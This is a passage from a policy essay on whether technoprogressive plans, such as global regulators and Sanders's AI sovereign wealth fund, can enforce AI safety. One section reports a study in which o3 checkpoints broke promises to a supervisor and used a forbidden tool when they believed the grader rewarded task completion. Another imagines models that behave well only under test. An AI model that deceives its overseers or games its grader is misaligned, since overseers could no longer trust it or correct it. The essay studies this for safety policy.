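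Most proposals use computing power to decide which projects need inspection because it is easier to count. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed begin regulation at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, so the strictest would cover projects 10,000 times smaller than the most lenient would. Any threshold would also need frequent revision. If better methods let developers train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a project that once needed a conspicuous data centre could fall below the limit, and the treaty's members would have to agree to inspect many more sites to keep the same chance of catching it.

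## Does technoprogressivism have a way to enforce safety?

However well diplomats design a treaty, somebody has to keep its limits up to date, inspect the sites and act against members that refuse to cooperate. Technoprogressives make enforceable regulation part of their safety claim, so they need to explain where the enforcement would come from. A critic who says they have no safety mechanism could mean three different things:

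- They have no technical method for making dangerous systems safe.
- They have no way to make powerful companies and states obey safety rules.
- They can't say who would build the institutions that enforce those rules.

All three complaints apply to the Technoprogressive Declaration of 2014. Hughes and the other drafters ask for regulation and transnational cooperation, but their text, which is under 500 words, names no agency, inspection power or penalty. These omissions aren't very damning, because the drafters wanted a short statement that many groups could sign.

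The longer texts are a better test. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) set out a plan for policing dangerous technology worldwide seven years before the Declaration. The commitments that Wood published on dw2 in July 2026 also cover catastrophic risk and resistance from the powerful.

### Why public ownership doesn't make AI safe

If a government bought a leading AI company and gave every citizen an equal share, the sale would not change the trained parameters that determine how the company's best model behaves. A model that would have deceived its old owners would therefore deceive the new ones too.

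New owners can spend more on safety research, test the model for longer or delay its release. But these decisions help only if the developer can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and recent research shows why that is difficult.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

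To tell them apart, the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was given a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool.

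The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports that late in training, a copy of the model that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, while a copy that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty did so 9 percent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, as the model's honesty came to depend more on what it had learned about the grader.

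These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The size of the trend also varied from test to test. But a developer who had only watched the late version under a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen it nearly always do what it said it would.

In some of their tests, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against a fictional European Union law, and the models followed the grader more often as training continued. The law covered trivial points of coding style, and they included it only as a control, so the result can't show how a model would treat a serious law. Still, a model that has learned to satisfy its grader won't necessarily follow a regulator's rules just because the regulator is democratic.

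### Paying for safety research

Technoprogressives can reply that they never meant distribution to replace safety research. In its 2014 summary of the position, IEET put regulation for safety before universal access. Hughes had also proposed national and international funds to pay for research into safer designs, protective technologies and ways to repair damage.

He thought the money had to be public because private companies see little profit in preventing a disaster that may never happen. His example was Project BioShield, a multibillion-dollar programme the United States began in 2004 to encourage the development of vaccines and treatments against biological weapons. Drug companies showed little interest because the main buyers would be governments filling stockpiles.

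Hughes also wanted a targeted tax on companies that profit from potentially catastrophic technologies, because they had already benefited from decades of public spending on basic science. He contrasted this with the Price-Anderson Act of the 1950s, which gave the American nuclear industry half a billion dollars of public insurance without making it plan for its waste. He also criticised Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic sites, which he said had spent taxpayers' money on pollution left by closed factories. But a tax on oil and chemical companies paid for much of Superfund in its first 15 years. Congress let that tax lapse in 1995 and did not begin to restore it until 2021. Superfund is therefore a better precedent for Hughes's tax than he allowed, though it also shows that such a tax can lapse while the danger remains.

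Hughes was cautious about what the research could achieve. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots with unalterable moral laws, but Hughes expected programming morality into a learning machine to work about as well as moral education works on people. He had more hope for secure constraints and failsafes that would still work if a system began pursuing its own goals. The o3 results suggest he was right to be cautious.

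Technoprogressives have no technical method of their own for ensuring safety, but political movements rarely do. They can offer researchers money and, if sharing the gains of technology slows the race to develop it, more time, though neither helps much if the safety problem turns out to be too hard.

### Do technological fixes make people safer?

Hughes proposed countering dangerous technology partly with more technology, including rapid countermeasures against rogue robots, machine intelligence and nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). Verdoux's *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), published in the IEET's own journal, attacked the faith that such fixes amount to progress.

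Verdoux's main example is grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed every living thing. Some futurists suggest defending against it with a swarm of police machines. Even if the police machines worked perfectly, humanity would only be about as safe as it was before anyone invented the first swarm, and would have to maintain an expensive defence. People who overlook that technology created the problem will count this as an advance.

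According to Verdoux, the number of categories of existential risk rose from one or two before 1945 to 23 in Bostrom's list. This is a weak measure, because anyone can lengthen a list by splitting a category, and some of Bostrom's entries are catch-alls for unforeseen dangers. Verdoux also compares the frequency of strikes by kilometre-wide asteroids, about one every half a million years, with the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that intelligent life has only a 50 percent chance of surviving this century. Such estimates are guesses, and Verdoux acknowledges that pessimists may be more likely to write books about extinction.

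The argument is strongest when many defences have to work at once. If 23 separate dangers each required a defence, and each defence had a 99 percent chance of holding for a century, there would be a 21 percent chance that at least one failed in that time.

Verdoux nevertheless concludes that transhumanism offers "the safest unsafe passage into the future", because bans would drive researchers underground and people with enhanced minds might handle the dangers better than we can now. In *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres, 2009), a shorter version published under another name, the same writer admits to having concentrated on how technology creates risks and set aside the possibility that defences might improve just as quickly. That possibility is crucial because technology makes the world more dangerous overall only if defences fall behind.

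Hughes can defend his plan without believing that progress is inevitable, and by March 2010 he had rejected that belief. "We may annihilate ourselves or regress," he wrote, adding that each new technology might carry as many risks as benefits. Once a virus exists, a vaccine is worth having even if it only restores last year's level of safety. Verdoux's argument is a bigger problem for the parts of the technoprogressive programme that would speed up invention. A government that funds both artificial general intelligence and defences against it may leave people no safer than if it had funded neither.

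### Hughes's plan for a global regulator

The plan Hughes published in 2007 is the most detailed technoprogressive answer to the complaint about compliance. He took the dangers of self-replicating technologies as seriously as Joy did, but wanted governments to regulate the technologies instead of giving them up. He thought voluntary codes and national laws could gain some time, especially if the leading countries restricted exports. But he thought states would eventually need binding transnational agreements, with agencies to watch for violations and verify compliance within countries and across borders. Defiance would trigger penalties "from economic sanctions to military force".

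Hughes expected the monitoring to be more invasive than nuclear inspections, and he gave examples for each technology:

- Laboratories would track their materials, keep records, and train and vet their staff. Machines that make DNA would carry electronic locators and refuse to produce dangerous pathogens, as the biologist George Church had proposed. Manufacturers would sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority.
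- Satellites would look for the heat given off by self-replicating machines that had escaped into the wild.
- The groups that fight computer viruses would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to detect software that had begun to act on its own.
- National and transnational authorities would review certain kinds of research before publication and remove dangerous details.

He also counted on open societies to help. He thought the worst threats would come from secret military programmes and from groups hiding in closed regimes. Trade unions and campaigners in a democracy can investigate a suspicious laboratory or an unusual pattern of disease, which people in a dictatorship often can't do.

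Suppose 500 people work on an illegal project, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.01 percent, the chance of a report falls to about 5 percent. Automation weakens this protection even in a free country. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew about the project, each with a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would be about 18 percent.

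### What Hughes admits about enforcement

Hughes acknowledged that any monitoring system can be deceived. He said even the right to inspect anywhere at any time was losing its value, because dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology could fit into a very small laboratory. For AI, he called the idea of a "facility" to inspect "completely irrelevant" and thought monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's information networks.

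That last admission now seems too pessimistic about controlling how AI is trained, but roughly right about controlling how it is used. Inspectors could find the large data centres that training requires, but once someone has downloaded or stolen a finished model, they can run it on far fewer computers in many more places. Hughes's agency would therefore have its best chance of enforcing safety before a model is finished. Afterwards it would have to monitor a vast number of ordinary computers, which would threaten everybody's privacy and might still fail.

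He also admits that the world has little power to punish rule-breakers. He points out that the United Nations could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate fully with weapons inspectors, and that Sudan obstructed an investigation of genocide in Darfur. The UN had more peacekeepers in the field than ever before, but it lacked money, and its members had shown little willingness to give it a permanent force to enforce world law.

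Hughes does not explain who would order military action or how much evidence they would need, which matters because force can cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one. Suppose an illegal AI project has a 5 percent chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, and bombing its data centres would only halve that chance because the state could rebuild them. The attack makes humanity safer only if it has less than about a 2.5 percent chance of starting an equally catastrophic war. An attack on a small, isolated country might meet that condition, but an attack on the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI projects, probably would not.

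The complaint about compliance is only partly true of Hughes. He describes the powers an enforcer would need, but by his own account nobody has them, and the most drastic power would be hardest to use against the states that matter most.

### Could the enforcer become the danger?

Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, doubts that a global regulator would work and worries about what an effective one might do. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) takes its name from the biblical story in which God stops a united humanity from building a tower to heaven by giving people different languages. Lerner thinks the division of humanity into separate nations has advantages that advocates of global governance overlook.

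He first makes the practical objection that countries expecting to gain a lot from AI or nanotechnology will not readily hand control to an international body. Even if they did, individuals and small groups could carry out cheap experiments in secret, and officials would need intrusive powers to catch them. Hughes concedes most of this, so the two disagree mainly about whether the attempt is worthwhile.

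Lerner also argues that a single global institution would discourage dissent and that separate teams solve problems better. If ten teams work independently and each has a 10 percent chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. This is a good argument for having several countries search for dangerous asteroids or develop vaccines, since everyone can benefit from one success.

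But the same arithmetic counts against him when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If ten countries regulate AI separately and each has a 10 percent chance of allowing a catastrophic project, the chance that at least one does is also 65 percent. Hughes's plan could accommodate many independent laboratories, which are better for inventing protection, under one set of safety limits, which is better for preventing a reckless project anywhere.

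Lerner thinks nation states act more decisively in a crisis because it is clearer whom they answer to, and he offers the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a model. The project was fast, but it is an odd example of accountability because most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. NASA's search for asteroids, which Congress openly funds and oversees, supports his point better.

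Lerner worries most that a global authority could become tyrannical. Its staff would have ordinary human faults and a mission to save humanity, which might make them overconfident and willing to override anyone who disagreed. New technology could make their power very hard to resist. Lerner says people shouldn't exaggerate this danger but thinks they should count it as a possible "global catastrophic risk" in its own right.

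This creates a dilemma for Hughes. To stop the most advanced projects, a regulator would have to be strong enough to compel the United States and China. But it would then be more powerful than any government, and if a small group captured it, no outside state could remove them. Wood's commitments also set an exceptionally high burden of proof for any arrangement that would be extremely difficult to reverse, as a global enforcer surely would be.

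Dividing the regulator's powers would help protect against tyranny. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear sites but leaves decisions about sanctions to the Security Council. National governments could keep their own armies and supply force only when a large majority agreed. But each safeguard gives a violator another chance to block action, as the permanent members' vetoes do in the Security Council. Technoprogressives would have to decide how much protection against tyranny to give up for faster enforcement, and neither Hughes nor Wood has worked this out.

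### Wood's commitments on power and risk

Writing on dw2, Wood assumes that powerful companies, armies and governments will resist accountability even when the rules are reasonable. He expects them to exploit loopholes, shape public opinion and undermine reforms, so he wants independent scrutiny, enforceable constraints and safe channels for whistleblowers.

In 2024, Wood published a fictional account of failed AI governance that used the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' wishes. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. According to Wood, the American aviation regulator ignored safety concerns because it did not want an American company to lose business to Airbus, its European rival. So even an established regulator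 with clear legal powers can fail when it identifies too closely with the industry it oversees.

The response to the second crash partly supports Lerner. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, so independent regulators made up for the failure of one. But they acted only after two crashes. With an existential risk, nobody would be left to learn from the first accident, or the survivors could not undo it.

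This is why Wood wants stronger evidence of safety as the possible harm grows. For catastrophic risks, he rejects the usual practice of testing a product, releasing it and fixing its faults later. A pathogen or a misaligned AI could escape during the tests, even from a supposedly secure site, so he wants clear evidence of safety at the design stage.

This standard is very demanding for AI. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before they build it, but AI developers usually discover what a model can do by training and testing it. If regulators applied Wood's rule literally, they might have to forbid training any model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Wood does not say whether he would accept such a ban.

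Regulators also need tests that can tell safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose that 20 percent of the models companies submit are unsafe and behave well only when a situation looks like a test. If a test passes 95 percent of the safe models and 95 percent of the unsafe ones, a model that passes still has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, so the regulator has learned nothing. If a better test still passes 95 percent of the safe models but only 20 percent of the unsafe ones, that chance falls to 5 percent. A law can require companies to run tests, but the protection it gives depends on technical research to improve those tests.

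Højmark and colleagues' method is a step towards a better test. They measured a tendency to follow the grader of 86 percentage points in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, compared with 33 in the original model. But the method requires access to the model's parameters or the developer's cooperation, so a regulator could use it on a company's unreleased model only if the law gave it that access.

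Wood demands that people remain able to correct high-stakes systems, however intelligent the machines become. He adds that human control is not enough if the humans in control are accountable to nobody. Technoprogressives contribute this concern with accountability, which a purely technical approach to safety leaves out. A perfectly obedient AI could be extremely dangerous if a dictator controlled it, and an off switch protects the public only if somebody who represents them can use it.

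### Who would build the institutions?

In 2007, Hughes called for a global movement strong enough to make companies and states put survival ahead of their own interests. He admitted that his proposal for powerful transnational agencies might sound as "quixotic" as a call to abolish the technologies. He said the task would be as difficult as creating the supranational authority that Albert Einstein had urged the United Nations to set up in 1947 to keep the peace. But he thought political change could come suddenly, as the collapse of the Soviet Union had, and he wanted the agencies in place before a disaster made the need for them obvious.

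Hughes gives no reason to expect this sudden change, although sudden changes do happen. The technoprogressive movement has always been small, and it would need allies with far more members and money. When Hughes repeated his call for transnational institutions ten years after the Declaration, he still did not say which governments might create them or why the most powerful governments would agree.

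Wood sees the gap more clearly. He describes his commitments as a checklist for judging institutions, and he concedes on his blog, dw2, that they are incomplete without a "credible account of the transition". That account would have to explain who can build the institutions, with what resources and powers, and how they could finish before existing governments lose the capacity to act. He separates designing institutions that deserve trust from giving them enough leverage that the most powerful companies and states can't opt out, and his commitments mostly address the design.

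He lists other conflicts he has not resolved. For instance, people's freedom to run their own lives can conflict with precautions against catastrophe, and local decision-making can conflict with the need for global rules. A regulator would face these conflicts in its first difficult case, so somebody would have to settle them before it began work.

The objection about who would build the institutions is therefore the strongest one against both the Declaration and the longer texts. It applies to almost any ambitious plan for global regulation, but it is more serious for technoprogressives than for most because their safety claim depends on enforceable rules. If nobody can build institutions to enforce those rules, technoprogressives are left with the weaker claim that sharing alone makes humanity safer, which few of them defend.

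Technoprogressives might do better to start with something smaller than a global authority. A group of countries with large markets could refuse to buy AI from any developer that did not provide the evidence of safety Wood asks for. They would not need unanimous agreement, an army or the consent of the leading AI powers, and companies that depended on foreign customers would have a strong reason to comply. But the measure would do almost nothing to restrain military laboratories, which have no customers to lose.

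## Do current plans to share AI's gains include safety controls?

In 2026, politicians and AI companies put forward several plans for sharing AI's gains within one country, which would not need a global authority. One would give the public a large voting stake in AI companies. Another would give the government power to block unsafe models. No plan fully combines sharing with enforceable regulation, although technoprogressives think the two belong together.

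### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would create a public wealth fund that owned half of every large AI company in the United States. Companies would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company, so the OpenAI Foundation's original 26 percent stake in OpenAI would shrink to 13 percent. A company that later issued more shares would have to give the fund an equal number, so the public's half could not shrink.

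The tax would apply to companies with annual sales of more than $200 million from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The Treasury would revise the calculation threshold every year as training became more efficient. Because liability depends on a company's sales and not on how dangerous it is, a well-funded laboratory could train an extremely capable model and owe no shares if it sold nothing.

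A seven-member board, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. One member would represent public safety or national security, and another would have experience developing, deploying or governing AI. No more than four members could belong to the same party. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

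Sanders says his plan for a sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies would let the public refuse harmful developments. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he wants to go further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by giving people "the ability to stand up and say no".

### What could half the votes stop?

If half of a company's directors represent the fund, they can block a proposal but can't pass one on their own, because a tied vote fails. They could therefore stop managers from training a risky model if the managers needed the board's approval. But if the managers already had the authority to train it, the fund's directors would have to pass a motion to stop them, and a tie would let the project continue. The bill does not require managers to ask the board before they train or release a model. Requiring this would make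 the public's votes much more useful for safety.

The votes would have real force in other ways. The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. The fund's directors could put the public's interests ahead of the company's profits without shareholders suing them. They would also learn about projects long before the public, although the bill sets up no channel for passing warnings to a safety regulator.

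The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so if a model might help someone build a biological weapon but would also save the company from bankruptcy, the commissioners would have to decide whether public safety or solvency mattered more.

The clause on competition could cause more trouble. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct or has that effect. Such clauses normally protect customers from price-fixing. But a fund that owned half of OpenAI, Anthropic and their American rivals would be unusually well placed to make them all slow down together, and the clause might forbid that. If their managers did not care about the public's half, the tax alone would not slow the companies down,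 for the same reason that a badly designed windfall clause would not.

The bill contains no safety tests, licences or duty to report accidents. Its penalties are for tax offences such as withholding shares, and could raise the fund's stake to 60 percent. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders complained that nobody had passed a single significant law to regulate AI, but his bill would leave most of that gap unfilled.

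The commission's power to stop a project would also let it direct one. A president whose party controlled Congress could fill four of the seven seats with loyal members, who would then vote half the shares of every leading AI company in the country. That control would be useful to a head of state planning an AI-enabled coup. The limits on removing commissioners would offer some protection if the courts enforced them.

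### Would the fund pay what Sanders promises?

Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, enough to pay $1,000 to each of roughly 342 million residents. Those payments would use $342 billion, leaving only $8 billion, or about $23 per person, for the fund's running costs and the healthcare, education, housing and environmental protection that the bill also mentions.

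Getting the cash would be harder. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so paying the fund $350 billion would mean paying private owners another $350 billion, for a total of $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not currently profitable.

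In the critical essay *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that technology companies usually reinvest their profits and that Sanders's promised 5 percent is roughly ten times what their shares typically pay. At a tenth of that rate, each American would receive about $100 a year. Cameron also doubts that the companies would keep their value after the government took half of them with the stated aim of being able to slow them down.

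Paying large dividends would itself slow the companies down, because they would have less money to spend on computing power. This might make people safer, although managers short of cash could cut safety research first. The effect on safety would also depend on what companies abroad did.

### What OpenAI and Trump have offered

OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company's plan, which would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited comments. It had received more than 400 by June.

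In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government shares. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) described a wider version in which every leading AI company would contribute a 5 percent stake. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the idea.

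If all the companies behind Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave 5 percent of their shares instead of 50, the fund would be worth about $700 billion. Paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give each American about $100 a year. If the shares were ordinary ones, the government would also get 5 percent of the votes, too few to block any decision on their own.

Altman's older plan was more ambitious. In 2021 he proposed an American Equity Fund, as Diamant (2026) recalls in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*. Companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year, and every adult would receive cash and shares. After about 28 years, roughly half of each company's shares would have come from these contributions. Nobody could vote all those shares as a block. This would protect people from a president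 who captured the fund, but it would also make it harder for the public to stop a project.

In June, President Trump talked about giving the public stakes in AI companies so that Americans would become partners. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that he also argued people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. His administration has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and many other companies. Those stakes give the government some influence, but he has not set out a plan for using stakes in AI companies to enforce safety.

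Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that such a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent far more than they earn, and a government that owned part of them would have a reason to help them. This is a guess about the companies' motives, and companies can also support public ownership because they expect AI to destroy jobs. Whatever their motives, the government's stake would give it a reason to avoid imposing safety rules that hurt their profits.

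### A British dividend for faster AI

In *A Piece of the Machine*, Liam Byrne (2026), a Labour member of the British parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. He wants the government to take a share of the profits when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company succeed. This is narrower than Sanders's tax, because the public would be paid only for something it had supplied.

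Byrne's main aim is to speed up the use of AI. Only a quarter of British businesses were using it in late 2025, and he fears that public hostility could slow adoption further, as protests against data centres have done in the United States. A fund would be an answer to voters who ask what they would gain from AI.

If Byrne's fund worked as he hopes, it would make AI more popular, which could make a necessary pause harder. But data centres need electricity, and Byrne describes companies like Microsoft being offered grid connections as late as 2033. If a government can demand a share of the profits in return for a faster connection, as he proposes, it could also demand evidence of safety. Its leverage would be greatest before the data centre opened.

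### Amodei's separate safety rules

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers the clearest safety controls of these proposals. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026, compares advanced AI to aircraft, which need official approval before they carry passengers. Independent testers would have to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers:

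- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over the AI system
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, because he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI.

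He treats sharing as a separate subject. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would support long-term income payments, perhaps funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He also mentions giving everyone an investment account. The government could therefore stop a model without owning any of the company that made it, and people could receive payments without anyone having to vote shares.

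The government's power would mainly cover deployment, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before asking to release it. The model could also escape or be stolen during development. Amodei accepts that stronger rules may become necessary, but he does not want to impose them yet. His own company would have to follow these rules, so he has an interest in what they require. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones.

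Amodei is also the only one of these proposers to give much attention to sharing across borders. He wants democracies to form a coalition that coordinates safety rules and spreads AI's economic benefits among its members, while denying advanced chips to adversaries. Sanders's bill describes AI as a product of humanity's collective knowledge but would pay only people in the United States, about 4 percent of humanity. A country that faced the same danger and got nothing would have no new reason to accept American safety rules.

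### After the November elections

None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. They differ in who could use them to stop a dangerous project:

| Plan | What the public would get | Who could stop a project | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half the shares and a yearly payment | A public commission, if the company needed the board's approval | In a Senate committee |
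| OpenAI's wealth fund | A stake in AI-driven growth | No new public veto | An idea for discussion |
| Trump's public stakes | Part of each company, on undecided terms | Depends on the deal | Trump told an interviewer in October that he "might" do it |
| Amodei's proposals | Income support if job losses are large and lasting | A government regulator, before or after release | Proposals to Congress |
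| Byrne's dividend fund | Part of the profits that public assets help create | No new safety regulator | One MP's suggestion |

BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no progress since the bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In June, Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so someone will have to introduce it again. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it.

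A change in control of Congress could matter more for reaching a compromise. Trump already likes public stakes, and a Democratic Congress could ask for safety tests in return for approving a fund. The risk is that Trump and Congress agree on the popular payments and postpone the tests.

### What do voters want?

A June survey by the research firm Verasight asked Americans whether they supported making AI firms transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund. According to Diamant, nearly 70 percent did, and 64 percent still did when told that Sanders backed the proposal. Diamant paraphrases the survey question, and its exact wording could matter a great deal. People might answer differently if it called the transfer a tax or mentioned that pension funds own some of the shares.

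Safety rules were even more popular. In the same survey, 81 percent supported letting the government block the release of AI systems it considered too risky, and 89 percent wanted companies to disclose their internal safety tests. So most people seemed willing to accept limits on AI without being paid first.

Byrne cites a British poll from May by the Policy Institute at King's College London, in which 65 percent of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7 percent expected society to share them fairly. Most respondents therefore expect an unfair result, but the poll doesn't show that they would support any particular fund.

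Neither set of reported results shows whether people would still support blocking a risky model if the block reduced their own AI payment, which is the conflict that matters most for safety. Researchers could test this by asking about a $300 cut, from a payment of $1,000 for some people and $20,000 for others, to see whether support for the block falls as people depend more on the money.

### Would people who live on AI dividends slow AI down?

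People who rely on AI dividends may resist anything that reduces them. Suppose the Sanders fund pays each American $1,023 a year, and a pause in AI development cuts the value of AI shares by 30 percent for a year. If the fund's draw and the companies' dividends both fell by 30 percent, the payment would drop to $716.

The loss would be much smaller if the fund also held other investments, or if it based its payments on its average value over several years, as Alaska's oil fund does. The table compares these designs in the first year of the pause, assuming the fund's other investments keep their value.

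| What the fund owns | Period used for the average | Payment during the pause | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares only | One year, as in the bill | $716 | $307 |
| AI shares only | Five years | $962 | $61 |
| 10 percent AI shares | One year | $992 | $31 |
| 10 percent AI shares | Five years | $1,017 | $6 |

A loss of $307 shouldn't persuade many people to accept a serious danger. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, a person would give up $307 to avoid a 1-in-42,000 chance of dying, which is far below most published estimates of the risk from advanced AI. If AI had taken most jobs and the payment were $30,000, the same 30 percent fall would cost $9,000, and the person would accept it only to avoid a risk of at least about 1 in 1,400. The conflict would therefore be mild at first and grow as people came to depend on the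 fund.

Voters may not make this calculation, because they would notice a smaller payment immediately but never see the disaster that a pause had prevented.

Alaska provides some evidence of how voters behave when they receive a dividend. The state created its Permanent Fund from oil revenues 50 years ago and has paid residents a dividend for decades. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half because the state was short of money. Two years later, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising much larger payments. Alaskans also rejected a higher tax on oil production in 2020, but that may have had other causes, since oil companies spent heavily against the tax and the state's jobs and public services also depend on oil. These cases show that people can defend a dividend fiercely, but they don't show that the dividend made Alaskans support more drilling.

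They could not protect the dividend completely. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill, it fell from $3,284 in 2022, when it included a one-off sum for energy costs, to $1,000 in 2025. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* values Alaska's fund at more than $89 billion. The fund invests in many industries around the world, so next year's dividend would hardly change if Alaska stopped producing oil tomorrow.

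Norway has separated its savings from oil even more thoroughly. Zuckerman reports that its fund, founded in 1990, now manages well over $2 trillion and invests in thousands of companies, all outside Norway. The government limits its regular spending from the fund to about 3 percent of the fund's value a year and pays no dividend to individuals.

Even so, Norway has continued to award licences for oil exploration, while Denmark decided in 2020 to stop awarding them and to end production by 2050. Denmark had much less oil left to give up, so the comparison doesn't prove that Norway's wealth explains the difference. Norwegian governments have also kept the waters around the Lofoten Islands closed to drilling for more than two decades, despite the money drilling could earn, so a rich public can evidently accept some limits on the industry that made it rich.

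Sanders cites both funds as precedents, but his would hold only AI shares, and its payments would depend on those companies' dividends. It could spread its money more widely, as Norway does, by selling most of its AI shares, but then it would lose the votes that are supposed to protect the public. Cameron similarly argues that the government can use its shares for influence or sell them to fund payments, but can't keep doing both.

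### Can an owner also be a fair regulator?

A state that owned half of an AI company would lose money when its own regulators stopped a product. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing them, but a government can still support a company by giving it contracts, restricting its rivals or approving its models too easily. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that even OpenAI's much smaller proposal raised questions about regulatory conflicts.

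Evidence from other industries suggests the problem is real. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned facilities violated the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act more often than privately owned ones, and that regulators were less likely to punish the public facilities. The regulators and the owners were usually separate bodies, so separating them was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

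It can still help to separate the body that regulates an industry from the one that promotes it or profits from it. The American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until critics persuaded Congress that the commission could not do both jobs properly. In 1974 Congress split it and gave safety to a new regulator. Norway separated the roles in its oil industry from the start. In 1972 it created a state company to produce oil and a directorate to oversee the industry, while a ministry set policy. In 2004 it moved safety into a separate agency. The state still owns two thirds of the company, now called Equinor.

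Supporters of public ownership could apply the same idea to AI. Sanders's commission could manage the shares while a regulator like Amodei's tested the models and decided which ones companies could release. The regulator would need its own funding, such as a fixed fee on computing power, so that blocking a model did not reduce its budget. It would also need authority over every dangerous project, including those at companies that sold nothing.

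Cameron asks why the government should buy shares if it wants to regulate. A regulator can treat every company alike, which Sanders's commission might not be allowed to do. The best answer is probably that directors can see and influence decisions that outside inspectors would miss, such as how much a company spends on safety research or whether it plans to train a risky model. The directors would be more useful if the law required them to report serious dangers to the regulator.

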